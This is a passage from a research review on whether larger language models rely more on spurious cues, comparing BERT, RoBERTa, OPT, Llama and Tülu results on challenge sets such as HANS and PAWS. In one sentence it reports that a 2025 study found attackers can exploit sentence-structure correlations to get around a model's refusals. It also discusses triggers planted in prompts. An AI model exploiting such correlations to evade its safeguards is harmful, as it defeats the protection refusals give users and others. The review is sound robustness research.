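$$\|w\|^2 \le a + \frac{b\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

while every classifier that uses the core feature and ignores the cue has

$$\|w\|^2 \ge \frac{c\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

for some positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. The cost of the shortcut grows with the number of minority examples, and the cost of the core feature grows with the whole dataset. If minority examples are rare enough, the shortcut is cheaper. With at most one minority example in 2,001 and a cue much cleaner than the core feature, a large enough classifier gets at least two-thirds of its worst group wrong. A classifier with no noise features, trained with upweighting on plenty of data, can get less than a quarter wrong.

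The argument also implies that deleting majority examples until the groups are equal in size should help. When Sagawa and colleagues did this on CelebA, only 3.4% of the training data remained, and the trend reversed, with larger networks having lower worst-group error. A large network trained on the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data with upweighting.

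This account of how size can hurt is convincing, but it assumes that training upweights minority examples. Developers fine-tuning a language model don't usually do this, because they seldom know which examples those are. The account also treats the noise in the core feature as fixed, but a larger pretrained model may be better at interpreting text before it sees any labelled example. If it misread the adjectives in 50 of the 1,000 reviews instead of 200, using the adjectives would take less memorising than using the topic, so the same tendency to memorise little would favour the core feature.

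### Worst-group accuracy under ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested the effect of size when no training examples are upweighted. They trained several families of image classifiers, and BERT on MNLI, varying both the number of layers and their width. For BERT and ResNet, one of the image families, they also compared pretrained models with randomly initialized ones.

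Larger models were generally no less accurate on their worst-performing group. Among pretrained models, worst-group accuracy improved with size on Waterbirds and MNLI and stayed about the same on two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer network cut worst-group error by about 18%. For models trained from scratch, size made almost no difference on any of the datasets.

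Extra parameters helped BERT only when it was pretrained. The models with and without pretraining had the same range of sizes and trained on the same MNLI pairs, with the same spurious cue (a negation word in the hypothesis) and the same exceptions to it. Greater capacity to fit the training data therefore cannot explain the improvement by itself. The natural explanation is that larger models get more out of pretraining.

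However, larger models still used the cue. Pham and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI with ordinary training, whereas earlier work had reached 77.7% with a method that uses group labels to focus training on the worst group.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found a less uniform picture. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on MNLI and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The spurious cue in CivilComments is any mention of a demographic identity, such as "Muslim" or "female", which is more common in toxic comments. They also varied class balancing, which gives each label equal weight or equal numbers in training. (It balances the labels, and does not require anyone to know the groups.)

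Worst-group accuracy improved greatly with size on MNLI, whose labels are already balanced. On CivilComments, scaling without balancing, or with an unsuitable kind of balancing, left worst-group accuracy flat or made it worse. Even with suitable balancing, it declined slightly once the models were large enough to classify every training comment correctly. BERT never fitted all the training data on MNLI. These results seem to fit the memorisation account, which predicts harm only when a model can fit all its training data. But fitting all the data is clearly not enough to cause the harm, because LaBonte and colleagues' image classifiers kept improving on Waterbirds and CelebA well past that point.

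### Compressed models

Researchers can also vary size by compressing a model, as developers often do to make it cheaper to run. Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024), in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, compared BERT-Base, which has 109 million parameters, with 18 compressed variants. Seven came from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They made others by pruning (removing parts of the network), by quantisation (storing its parameters less precisely) and by changing its vocabulary.

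On MNLI, worst-group accuracy mostly fell as the models got smaller, and the smaller models did worse on examples where the negation cue misleads. The distilled models included a BERT-Small with 29 million parameters, so this is close to a direct test of link A on the pair of models that Biju and colleagues used in 2022. Worst-group accuracy also fell with model size on SCOTUS, a dataset of US Supreme Court opinions classified by subject, and was zero for distilled models with fewer than six layers.

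The result was again the opposite on CivilComments, where most compressed models had higher worst-group accuracy than BERT-Base, including one with only 4 million parameters. Gee and colleagues suggested that BERT-Base overfits this dataset and that a smaller model has less capacity to do so.

Two studies with different methods have found that larger BERT models can do worse on CivilComments, so the result is probably real. It is less clear whether the larger models do worse because they rely on the identity cue. The dataset has nearly eight non-toxic comments for every toxic one. A model that predicts "non-toxic" too often will do badly on toxic comments whether or not they mention an identity, so its worst-group accuracy will be low even if it ignores the cue. The large effect of class balancing in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments suggests that class imbalance causes some of the problem.

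The method used to compress a model can matter as much as the resulting size. DistilBERT and one version of TinyBERT each have 67 million parameters, but DistilBERT had lower worst-group accuracy on MNLI and CivilComments and higher on SCOTUS. That version of TinyBERT also outperformed the full-sized BERT-Base on MNLI.

### Learning from the exceptions

Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is the best-studied cue in natural language inference apart from negation, and it predicts entailment. HANS, a challenge set from 2019, contains pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", where every word of the hypothesis is in the premise but the premise does not entail it. Half the pairs in HANS are entailments, so a model that always follows the cue scores 50%.

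In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The base version of BERT has 110 million parameters and the large version has 340 million. They ran a second comparison on deciding whether two Quora questions are paraphrases. Its challenge set, PAWS, has pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

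| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, not pretrained | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

On HANS, the large version of each model beat the base version, by 8.9 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa at the base size gained 11.6 points, a larger gain than from tripling BERT's size. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT, but its pretraining differed in other ways too, so the extra text may not explain the whole gain.

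Gains on PAWS were small. The best model scored only two points higher than the BERT model without pretraining, and RoBERTa-large scored lower than RoBERTa-base, although RoBERTa-large's results varied a lot between runs.

Tu and colleagues explained both results by looking for minority examples in the training data. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. In 727 of them, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but the label is not entailment. Although these are fewer than one pair in 500, pretrained models might still learn from them that word overlap does not always mean entailment.

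To test this, they ranked all the non-entailment pairs in MNLI by word overlap, deleted increasing numbers of those with the highest overlap, and retrained the models. HANS accuracy fell as they deleted more. When the deletions reached 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored near chance, no better than models without pretraining. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. The large RoBERTa was slightly more robust than the others, but its accuracy fell too.

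Deleting the minority examples removed the larger models' advantage, so that advantage must have come largely from those examples. If pretraining had taught the larger models that shared words don't guarantee entailment, they should have kept most of it. Greater size and more pretraining seem to make a model better at learning from a few exceptions, without making it immune to the cue.

The experiment does not show that the 727 pairs alone were responsible. Deleting 6.4% of MNLI removes roughly 25,000 pairs, most of which have high but incomplete overlap. Without them, the training data has almost no counterexamples to the rule "high overlap means entailment", so a model of any size would probably learn the rule unless it could already recognize entailment.

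Results within HANS fit the same explanation. In its misleading pairs, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, copies an unbroken run of them, or copies a complete grammatical unit. Tu and colleagues found that 85% of the 727 minority examples in MNLI were of the first type. The base RoBERTa model scored 88.5% on that type in HANS, compared with 63.9% on copied runs and 70.0% on copied units.

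PAWS is harder for two reasons. The Quora training data has only 247 minority examples like those in PAWS, and each of them seems to teach a model less. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%. With about 12,000 PAWS examples, the models struggled to reach 90%. The sentences in PAWS are longer and more complex, and the pairs differ in subtler ways. Size may therefore help only when the exceptions are numerous enough and simple enough to learn from. (Training on several related tasks at once improved the PAWS results more than extra size did.)

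### Size and length of training

Minority examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI test pairs stopped improving after about five passes through the training data, but its accuracy on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments kept rising until about the tenth pass. A model whose training stops when ordinary accuracy levels off will therefore rely on the cue more than one trained for longer.

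Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, varied model size and training length together. They used only the part of HANS with rearranged words, and reported accuracy separately for pairs where the overlap cue gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. The accuracies are medians over six runs, in per cent.

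| Model | Passes through MNLI | Cue is right | Cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

After one pass through the training data, the base RoBERTa still relied almost entirely on the overlap cue, while the large one had mostly stopped using it. Their accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs differed by only about two points, so standard tests would hardly have revealed this difference. After six passes, the base model nearly matched the large model's result after one, so at least for this cue, part of the advantage of size is that a larger model needs fewer passes to stop relying on it.

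Bandel and colleagues measured reliance by the gap between the last two columns. Between one pass and six, the base BERT's gap shrank from 93.7 points to 18.5. But after six passes it was right on only 62.0% and 43.5% of the two kinds of pair, on average little better than guessing, so it relied less on the shortcut but hadn't learned to do the task. The large BERT's gap after six passes was only slightly smaller, at 14.6 points, but the model was far more accurate on both kinds.

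The two measures can also differ on which model relies more on the cue. On the paraphrase task, Bandel and colleagues tested ELECTRA, another relative of BERT. After one pass, the large version got 98.4% of pairs right when overlap pointed to the correct answer and 23.9% when it pointed to the wrong one. The base version got 89.3% and 17.5%. The large model relies more on overlap as measured by the gap between its two scores, but it also gets more of the misleading pairs right. An attacker who can only add or exploit overlap would find slightly fewer pairs that fool the larger model.

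Bandel and colleagues also looked for the source of the advantage in pretrained models, before any fine-tuning. They ranked 3,000 sentences by the probability a set of language models assigned them, then compared pretrained models on the two ends of the ranking. On probable sentences, the large BERT and RoBERTa had slightly lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than the base versions, by 4% and 8%. On improbable sentences, their perplexity was 15% and 33% lower. This suggests that larger pretrained models handle rare patterns better, which agrees with Pham and colleagues' finding that size helped BERT only after pretraining. The evidence is only suggestive, because predicting an unusual sentence is different from learning a rule from a few unusual labels.

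### Fine-tuned models up to 13 billion parameters

BERT and RoBERTa were already small by the standards of 2023. That year, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the shuffled-sentence experiments, tested a much larger set of models in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They fine-tuned 19 models from five families, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and evaluated them on the challenge sets most common in earlier research.

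They reported the best result on each challenge set among models with at least 85% accuracy on ordinary test data. Challenge sets for sentiment had become easy, with top scores of about 95%. Several of those for inference and paraphrase had not:

| Challenge set | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| HANS, rearranged words | 98.9 |
| HANS, copied grammatical units | 71.2 |
| HANS, copied runs of words | 70.3 |
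| ANLI, third round | 49.6 |
| PAWS | 50.9 |

ANLI's writers looked for inference pairs that strong models got wrong, so a low score there may reflect difficulty as much as reliance on shortcuts. The HANS results are easier to interpret. Even the best models had solved only the part with rearranged words, which is also where Tu and colleagues found most of MNLI's minority examples. Some of the models in this comparison were trained on SNLI instead of MNLI, so those examples may not explain every model's results.

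A model did not need to be very large to solve that part of HANS. A DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 98.5%, and a T5 model with 11.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 98.9%. Changing the training data could help more than changing the model. Gupta and colleagues also trained the same T5 model on WANLI, a higher-quality inference dataset, and it no longer failed on any part of HANS, although its accuracy on ordinary WANLI pairs was only 78.3%.

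They then gave models CheckList tests, which use simple examples to check one ability at a time. The 53 tests for the Quora paraphrase task covered abilities such as handling synonyms, negation, the order of events and typos. All 19 models had more than 89% accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs. Their CheckList accuracy was much lower, down to 51% for the smallest OPT model, and no model exceeded 95% on half or more of the tests.

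Larger models generally did better within each family, but their accuracy levelled off well short of perfect. On several tests, accuracy fell by about ten points from one size to the next one up. On seven tests, no model of any size scored above 60%. Two newer 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, did no better than the largest T5.

CheckList results are weaker evidence about link A than challenge sets are. A model that fails a test on negation may be relying on word overlap, or it may never have learned how negation works in that kind of sentence. The tests show that high accuracy on ordinary data can hide basic failures at every size up to 13 billion parameters. They give no sign that larger models fail more often overall, though we would expect them to if greater size generally increased the use of shortcuts.

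### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

All these comparisons date from 2020 to 2024, and their largest models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Recent work confirms that training can still teach language models spurious cues. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to further train a pretrained model: on good answers to imitate, on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and on single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. They put a spurious pattern into either 10% or 90% of the training examples for mathematics, instruction-following and question-answering tasks. Models often, but not always, performed worse with the higher share, and no method was best in every case.

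Sentence structure can also be a spurious cue. If training examples on a subject tend to share a grammatical pattern, a model may learn to treat the pattern as a sign of that subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on such correlations, and that an attacker can exploit them to get around a model's refusals. This is an example of link B in models much larger than BERT. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are less certain, because outsiders cannot check whether their training data contained the correlation.

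In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), researchers trained models on facts about individuals, with spurious correlations of varying strength in the data, and then trained them to answer "I don't know" about individuals who weren't in that data. Stronger correlations made the models worse at recalling facts and less likely to say "I don't know" when they should. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not reduce these problems. This is evidence against the idea that larger models are generally less vulnerable to spurious correlations, but it doesn't show that they are more vulnerable. The experiment also covered a narrow range of sizes and measured recall and refusal, which size may affect differently from classification.

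Other recent work gives the dataset a larger role. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from MNLI pairs, which should make many of them impossible to judge. A fine-tuned base RoBERTa kept 72% of its advantage over random guessing, so it was still right about 73% of the time. On ANLI, whose construction leaves fewer easy cues, a larger RoBERTa kept only 24% of its advantage. Most of the prompted models they tested showed a similar contrast between the two datasets. They concluded that this kind of robustness depends more on the benchmark than on the model. Comparing model sizes on MNLI alone may therefore be a poor guide to how much models rely on cues in other tasks.

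"Size" can also mean the number of parameters that fine-tuning can change. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which used language models to predict who is susceptible to misinformation, trained either a whole model or only its final classifying layer. It then removed a shortcut feature from the input and counted how often the answer changed. For a Qwen model on one dataset, the answer changed in 11% of cases after full training and in none after training only the final layer. For the other models and datasets, the differences were small, and answers seldom changed under either method.

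The experiment separates the number of parameters adjusted during fine-tuning from the quality of pretraining, which tend to increase together in most comparisons of model size. More parameters give a model more capacity to fit a cue or memorise the exceptions. Better pretraining makes core features easier to use and exceptions easier to learn from. In ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, the benefit of pretraining has usually been larger than the effect of added capacity. The 2022 claim is plausible if one considers only capacity.

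## Does greater size make prompted models rely more on spurious cues?

A prompted model can pick up spurious cues from its prompt or from earlier training. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, concluded that larger models rely more on cues of both kinds, the opposite of what most experiments on fine-tuned models had found. But their detailed results are much less consistent than that conclusion suggests, and tests on some newer and larger models have found no clear effect of size.

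### Cues planted in the prompt

People often prompt a model by putting a few solved examples before the question. The model infers the task from them, which is called in-context learning. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models also pick up spurious cues from these examples. They wrote prompts with four labelled texts and added a trigger to the end of every text that had one chosen label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label and measured how far accuracy fell. For example, if the positive reviews in the prompt all end with "movie", a model using the shortcut will call a negative review positive when it ends with "movie".

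Adding the trigger only to the prompt, or only to the test texts, changed accuracy by a few points. The larger drops therefore came from an association the models picked up from the prompt. The table averages the results over two datasets of film reviews and one of product reviews.

| Model | Accuracy without a trigger (%) | Drop with word trigger (points) | Drop with sentence trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
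| GPT2-base | 51.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT2-large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 87.8 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT-2.7B | 85.3 | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 90.0 | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT-13B | 93.3 | 20.2 | 33.2 |

Tang and colleagues described this as inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones. Word triggers lowered accuracy by an average of 1.04 points for GPT2-base and 33.71 points for GPT2-large. But GPT2-base was close to guessing even without a trigger, so it had less accuracy to lose. Its accuracy could still have fallen to zero if it had always followed the trigger, and the sentence trigger did lower it by 42.5 points on the product reviews. More fundamentally, GPT2-base had learned almost nothing about sentiment from the four examples, so much of the contrast may just mean that GPT2-large was better at learning from a prompt.

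The OPT models are a better test because all four could do the task. With the word trigger, OPT-13B's performance dropped about twice as much on average as that of any smaller version. The drop did not grow steadily with size among the smaller models, and it was smaller for OPT-2.7B than for OPT-1.3B on every dataset. Results on a fourth dataset, of offensive social media posts, fit the claim better, with a drop of 5.4 points for OPT-1.3B and 15.2 for OPT-13B.

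With the sentence trigger, the average drop hardly depended on size. On the product reviews, OPT-13B lost 34.6 points, while the three smaller OPT models lost between 49 and 59. OPT-13B also had the highest average accuracy of the four with that trigger, at about 60%. GPT2-large, which is smaller than all the OPT models, lost more than any of them with either trigger.

Tang and colleagues also claimed inverse scaling for a second kind of task, copying a film director's name or a departure date from a text. They put a marker such as "##" on both sides of the correct answer in the prompts, but around something else, such as an actor's name, in the test texts. Their OPT results contradict the claim. OPT-13B lost less than OPT-1.3B in all four comparisons, and in one of them it lost 6.6 points while OPT-1.3B lost 15.6.

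### Is following the trigger a mistake?

In this experiment, a model could label every example in the prompts correctly by using either the text's sentiment or the presence of the trigger. Larger fine-tuned models have often relied less on a cue because they learned from minority examples, in which the cue and the label disagree, but these prompts contain none.

One reason to call the trigger rule a mistake is that the prompt usually names the task. The basic template put "Review:" before each text and "Sentiment:" before its label, and a review's sentiment doesn't depend on whether it ends with "movie". But the triggers worked about as well with a template that used only "Input:" and "Prediction:", where the label words were the only hint about the task.

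However, people use in-context learning to get a model to adopt a rule from examples, and sometimes the rule they want is arbitrary. A company might want every message containing "##" sent to the same department, and a model that ignored the pattern would do that job worse. So if larger models follow planted triggers more, it may be because they are better at in-context learning in general, not because they are especially prone to using spurious cues. Either way, anyone who knows that a prompt contains such a pattern can exploit it.

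However, in prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four. This is hard to explain as reasonable learning, because one example is weaker evidence for the trigger rule than four and should have had less effect. Perhaps the models were partly copying the label of whichever example looked most like the test text, and a single example with the trigger stood out more.

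### Why a larger model might be easier to distract

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offered a mathematical explanation in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* In their simplest setting, each example is a list of numerical features, and its label is a weighted sum of some of them. The model is a very small version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It sees solved examples in its prompt and predicts the label of a new one, averaging over the examples to estimate how each feature relates to the label. Its size, $r$, is the number of features it can take into account. They proved that the best model of size $r$ keeps the $r$ features that varied most in pretraining and ignores the rest.

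Suppose the label depends only on features that a model of size $r$ already covers. A larger model of size $r'$ then has a higher expected squared error, by approximately

$$\frac{r'-r}{M}\,\big(S+\sigma^2\big),$$

where $S$ is the variance in the labels that the relevant features explain and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of random errors in the labels. With $S = \sigma^2 = 1$ and 16 examples, going from 2 features to 10 adds $8/16 \times 2 = 1$ to the error, as much as the whole variance the model is trying to predict. With 160 examples it adds only 0.1.

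The extra error comes from accidental correlations. An irrelevant feature, such as review length, is unrelated to the label over thousands of examples, but in a prompt with 16 examples the longer reviews may happen to be mostly positive. The larger model uses this chance correlation, while the smaller one cannot represent the feature at all. Under the same theory, size helps when the label depends on features that the smaller model leaves out, because no number of examples can make up for their absence.

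Shi and colleagues proved a similar result for a two-layer network, where size is the number of attention heads (parallel units that each combine information from across the text). If 4 of 64 features matter for the task, a network just large enough to cover those 4 takes in 3/7 as much irrelevant noise as one that covers all 64.

The theory explains how size could increase reliance on a cue in a short prompt, but it doesn't establish whether this happens in real models. Even GPT2-base has many layers and can represent far more than ten features. A large model may also learn during pretraining which features to ignore in a given task, whereas the toy model ranks features only by how much they vary.

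Shi and colleagues tested the theory on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model prompts with 16 examples and swapped a growing share of the labels. The larger models were more accurate at first but lost more accuracy as the swaps increased, while the smallest ones hardly changed. Following the wrong labels is an error when there are only a few of them, but when every "positive" has become "negative" and vice versa, the examples consistently show the reverse of the usual task. A model that learns this reversed task scores near zero because the test keeps the original labels. The small models' accuracy may therefore have held steady because they ignored the labels in the prompt.

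Shi and colleagues also added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured attention, which is roughly how much the network draws on each part of the text. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the review, while Llama 2 70B attended to both the review and the added sentence. This fits the theory, but the measurements cover only the final layer of two models, and a model can attend to a sentence without changing its answer.

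In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put either a false statement or a random word before prompts such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much this raised the model's score for a wrong word in the added text. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. False statements, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", raised the wrong word's score by 9.69 in the smallest model but only 2.30 in the largest. Random words, such as "Calculator", had a larger effect in the largest model, where the increase was 1.97, than in the smallest, where it was 0.82. In the Pythia family, too, the effect of false statements fell with size while that of random words rose.

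Like Tang and colleagues' triggers, the random word has no bearing on the question, and here larger models do seem more prone to repeat it mechanically. But a boost is a change in a word's score, which doesn't necessarily make the model answer wrongly. In the largest model, a boost of 1.97 makes "Calculator" about seven times as likely relative to an unaffected word, but "Calculator" was a very unlikely answer to begin with. The models are also old and lack the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

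### Cues from earlier training

A model can use a cue even when the prompt does not contain one. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested prompted models on natural language inference with six types of cue. Three came from HANS, the word-overlap challenge set. They created the other three by adding a harmless phrase with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis, by repeating a phrase such as "and red is red" at various positions, and by rewriting the premise in the style of the Bible.

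They concluded that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts unless the prompt asked for reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of three Llama 2 chat models on HANS pairs where word overlap points to the wrong answer. The examples in the prompt were ordinary MNLI pairs.

| Prompt | How the hypothesis uses the premise | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Rearranged words | 40.0 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
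| No examples | Copied runs of words | 46.4 | 6.0 | 53.8 |
| No examples | Copied grammatical units | 25.4 | 0.8 | 34.9 |
| Three examples | Rearranged words | 75.3 | 48.5 | 3.6 |
| Three examples | Copied runs of words | 59.5 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Three examples | Copied grammatical units | 33.1 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| Three examples with reasoning | Rearranged words | 34.9 | 51.1 | 66.2 |
| Three examples with reasoning | Copied runs of words | 37.7 | 37.2 | 54.0 |
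| Three examples with reasoning | Copied grammatical units | 42.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 |

With three plain examples in the prompt, the trend is clear. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, the 70B model got only 3.6% of the misleading pairs right but 100% of the pairs where the premise does entail the hypothesis, because it answered "entailment" to almost everything. It didn't do this on ordinary MNLI pairs, where it scored 57.8% and always answering "entailment" would give about 33%, so word overlap probably did influence its answers on HANS.

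The 7B model's score of 75.3% overstates its resistance to the cue. It scored only 40.2% on ordinary pairs, and in the tests without examples it answered "neutral" too often. HANS counts "neutral" as correct on the misleading pairs, so a weak model that favours this answer can score well on them without having overcome the overlap shortcut.

Other families break the pattern. GPT-4 scored 99.3% on the same pairs with the same kind of prompt. OpenAI has not published its size, but it is very probably larger than Llama 2 70B. ChatGLM3-6B, the smallest model in the study, scored 0.0%. (It also scored only 35.6% on ordinary pairs, so it may have been answering "entailment" regardless of overlap.)

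The choice of examples also affected accuracy greatly. Yuan and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On misleading pairs with rearranged words, it scored 83.8% without examples, 38.7% with three MNLI examples and 90.3% with examples from the challenge data. Three different MNLI examples might have produced a different trend with model size.

Without examples, the Llama 2 trend disappeared. The three sizes were about equal on rearranged words, and the 70B model was the best on copied runs and copied units. The 13B model was by far the worst on those two, so comparing only the two smaller models would suggest inverse scaling.

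Results for the newer Llama 3 models are mixed. Without examples in the prompt, the 70B version beat the 8B version on misleading pairs whose hypothesis rearranged words from the premise, 96.8% to 89.2%, but did worse when the hypothesis copied a run of words, 39.9% to 48.3%. The gap was larger when the hypothesis copied a whole grammatical unit, where the 70B version got 11.1% right and the 8B version 40.1%. A typical pair of this last kind has the premise "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and the hypothesis "The student waited". The 70B version was clearly better on ordinary pairs, so its lower score on copied units is good evidence that a more capable model can rely more on a particular cue.

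Stronger models also lost more accuracy in the negation test. When the hypotheses gained a phrase such as "and green is not red", GPT-4's accuracy without examples fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, while Llama 2 7B's fell only from 42.1% to 37.7%. GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often, as a model relying on the negation shortcut would. It answered "neutral" to some pairs that used to be entailments, which is arguably defensible because the premise doesn't mention green or red. GPT-4 was still far more accurate than Llama 2 7B.

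Asking models to reason step by step changed the results more than size did. When the examples in the prompt included a written analysis, Llama 2 70B's accuracy on rearranged words rose from 3.6% to 66.2%, making it the best of the three sizes. Asking for reasoning without giving examples raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on copied units from 11.1% to 71.6%, slightly above the 8B version. But its accuracy on true entailments fell from 83.9% to 48.5%, so some of the gain came from answering "entailment" less often. With reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy on misleading pairs with copied runs also fell, from 73.5% to 61.3%. Still, models that can largely avoid a shortcut when asked to reason must have some grasp of the core features. Tests that require an immediate answer may miss this ability, which seems to be greater in the larger models.

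### Longer reasoning and longer answers

Longer reasoning can make models rely more on spurious cues. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found tasks where reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one task, models predicted a student's grade from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew.

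When told to reason for longer, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and several others showed no clear trend. In using sleep and stress, the models were acting on a plausible but wrong assumption. These features were not spurious cues in the strict sense, because the prompt contained no data in which they predicted grades. When Gema and colleagues added 8 or 16 students with their real grades to the prompt, most of the problem went away. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the examples instead created the false association, so the effect of examples depends on whether they show that the cue is unreliable.

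Irrelevant text could also lower accuracy when a model reasoned at length. When asked how many fruits "an apple and an orange" makes, in a question that also contained unrelated probability statements, Claude Opus 4 almost always answered correctly if it did not reason first. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%.

None of this is evidence about model size. Gema and colleagues also tested models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. Longer reasoning hardly hurt performance on these tasks, so extra parameters and extra reasoning seem to cause different kinds of failure.

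Inverse scaling is fairly rare, and it need not involve spurious cues. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that it occurred in 12 of 204 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Hakim gave 1,485 standard benchmark problems to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with 70 billion or more.

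Hakim attributed the larger models' mistakes to reasoning errors introduced by their long answers. On the 115 problems, the larger models wrote 59% more text than the small ones. When seven of the models had to answer briefly, the large ones gained 26.3 percentage points and the small ones lost 3.1, which cut the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. With brief answers, the large models moved ahead on the mathematics and science problems.

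These numbers probably exaggerate the effect. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change to the prompt would probably help the large models and hurt the small ones. He also chose the large models for the second experiment partly because they showed the problem strongly. On reading comprehension, brief answers did not narrow the gap at all. The study is still a useful warning about link A, because a larger model can give more wrong answers on some set of problems without relying more on spurious cues.

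### Newer models with known training data

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters to plant a known cue, a correlation between subject and sentence structure. They then prompted the models with facts about one subject in the sentence structure of another. Accuracy fell by 51 points in the smallest model, 41 in the middle one and 54 in the largest.

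A second test in the same study gives some support to link A. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts, switching to another subject's wording lowered accuracy by 9 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 12 for the 7-billion and 34 for the 13-billion. But the largest model's accuracy had more room to fall, because it was 84% on paraphrases within a subject, against 53% for the smallest. After the switch, the largest model scored 50%, still above the smallest model's 44%.

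*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied cues that developers had accidentally left in training data. An automated search found signs of such cues in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, all from late 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Something about the form of the question apparently triggered a learned tendency to contradict the user.

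The developers of those models keep their training data private, so Murray and colleagues traced causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses come from one set of programming exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions about other subjects with computer code.

The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims in questions with the same wording, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Murray and colleagues trained new versions without the false claims, or with added true claims and correct answers, and these versions denied fewer true facts. The added true claims are minority examples, which have much the same effect in fine-tuned classifiers.

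Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data, so comparing them is one of the cleanest tests of link A on modern models. Murray and colleagues added three known cues to ordinary prompts and counted how often the associated behaviour appeared. One cue, the phrase "Write a Python function", made the models skip their usual introduction. All three sizes had clearly learned the cues. The 8-billion-parameter model was the most consistently affected, but there was no obvious trend with size.

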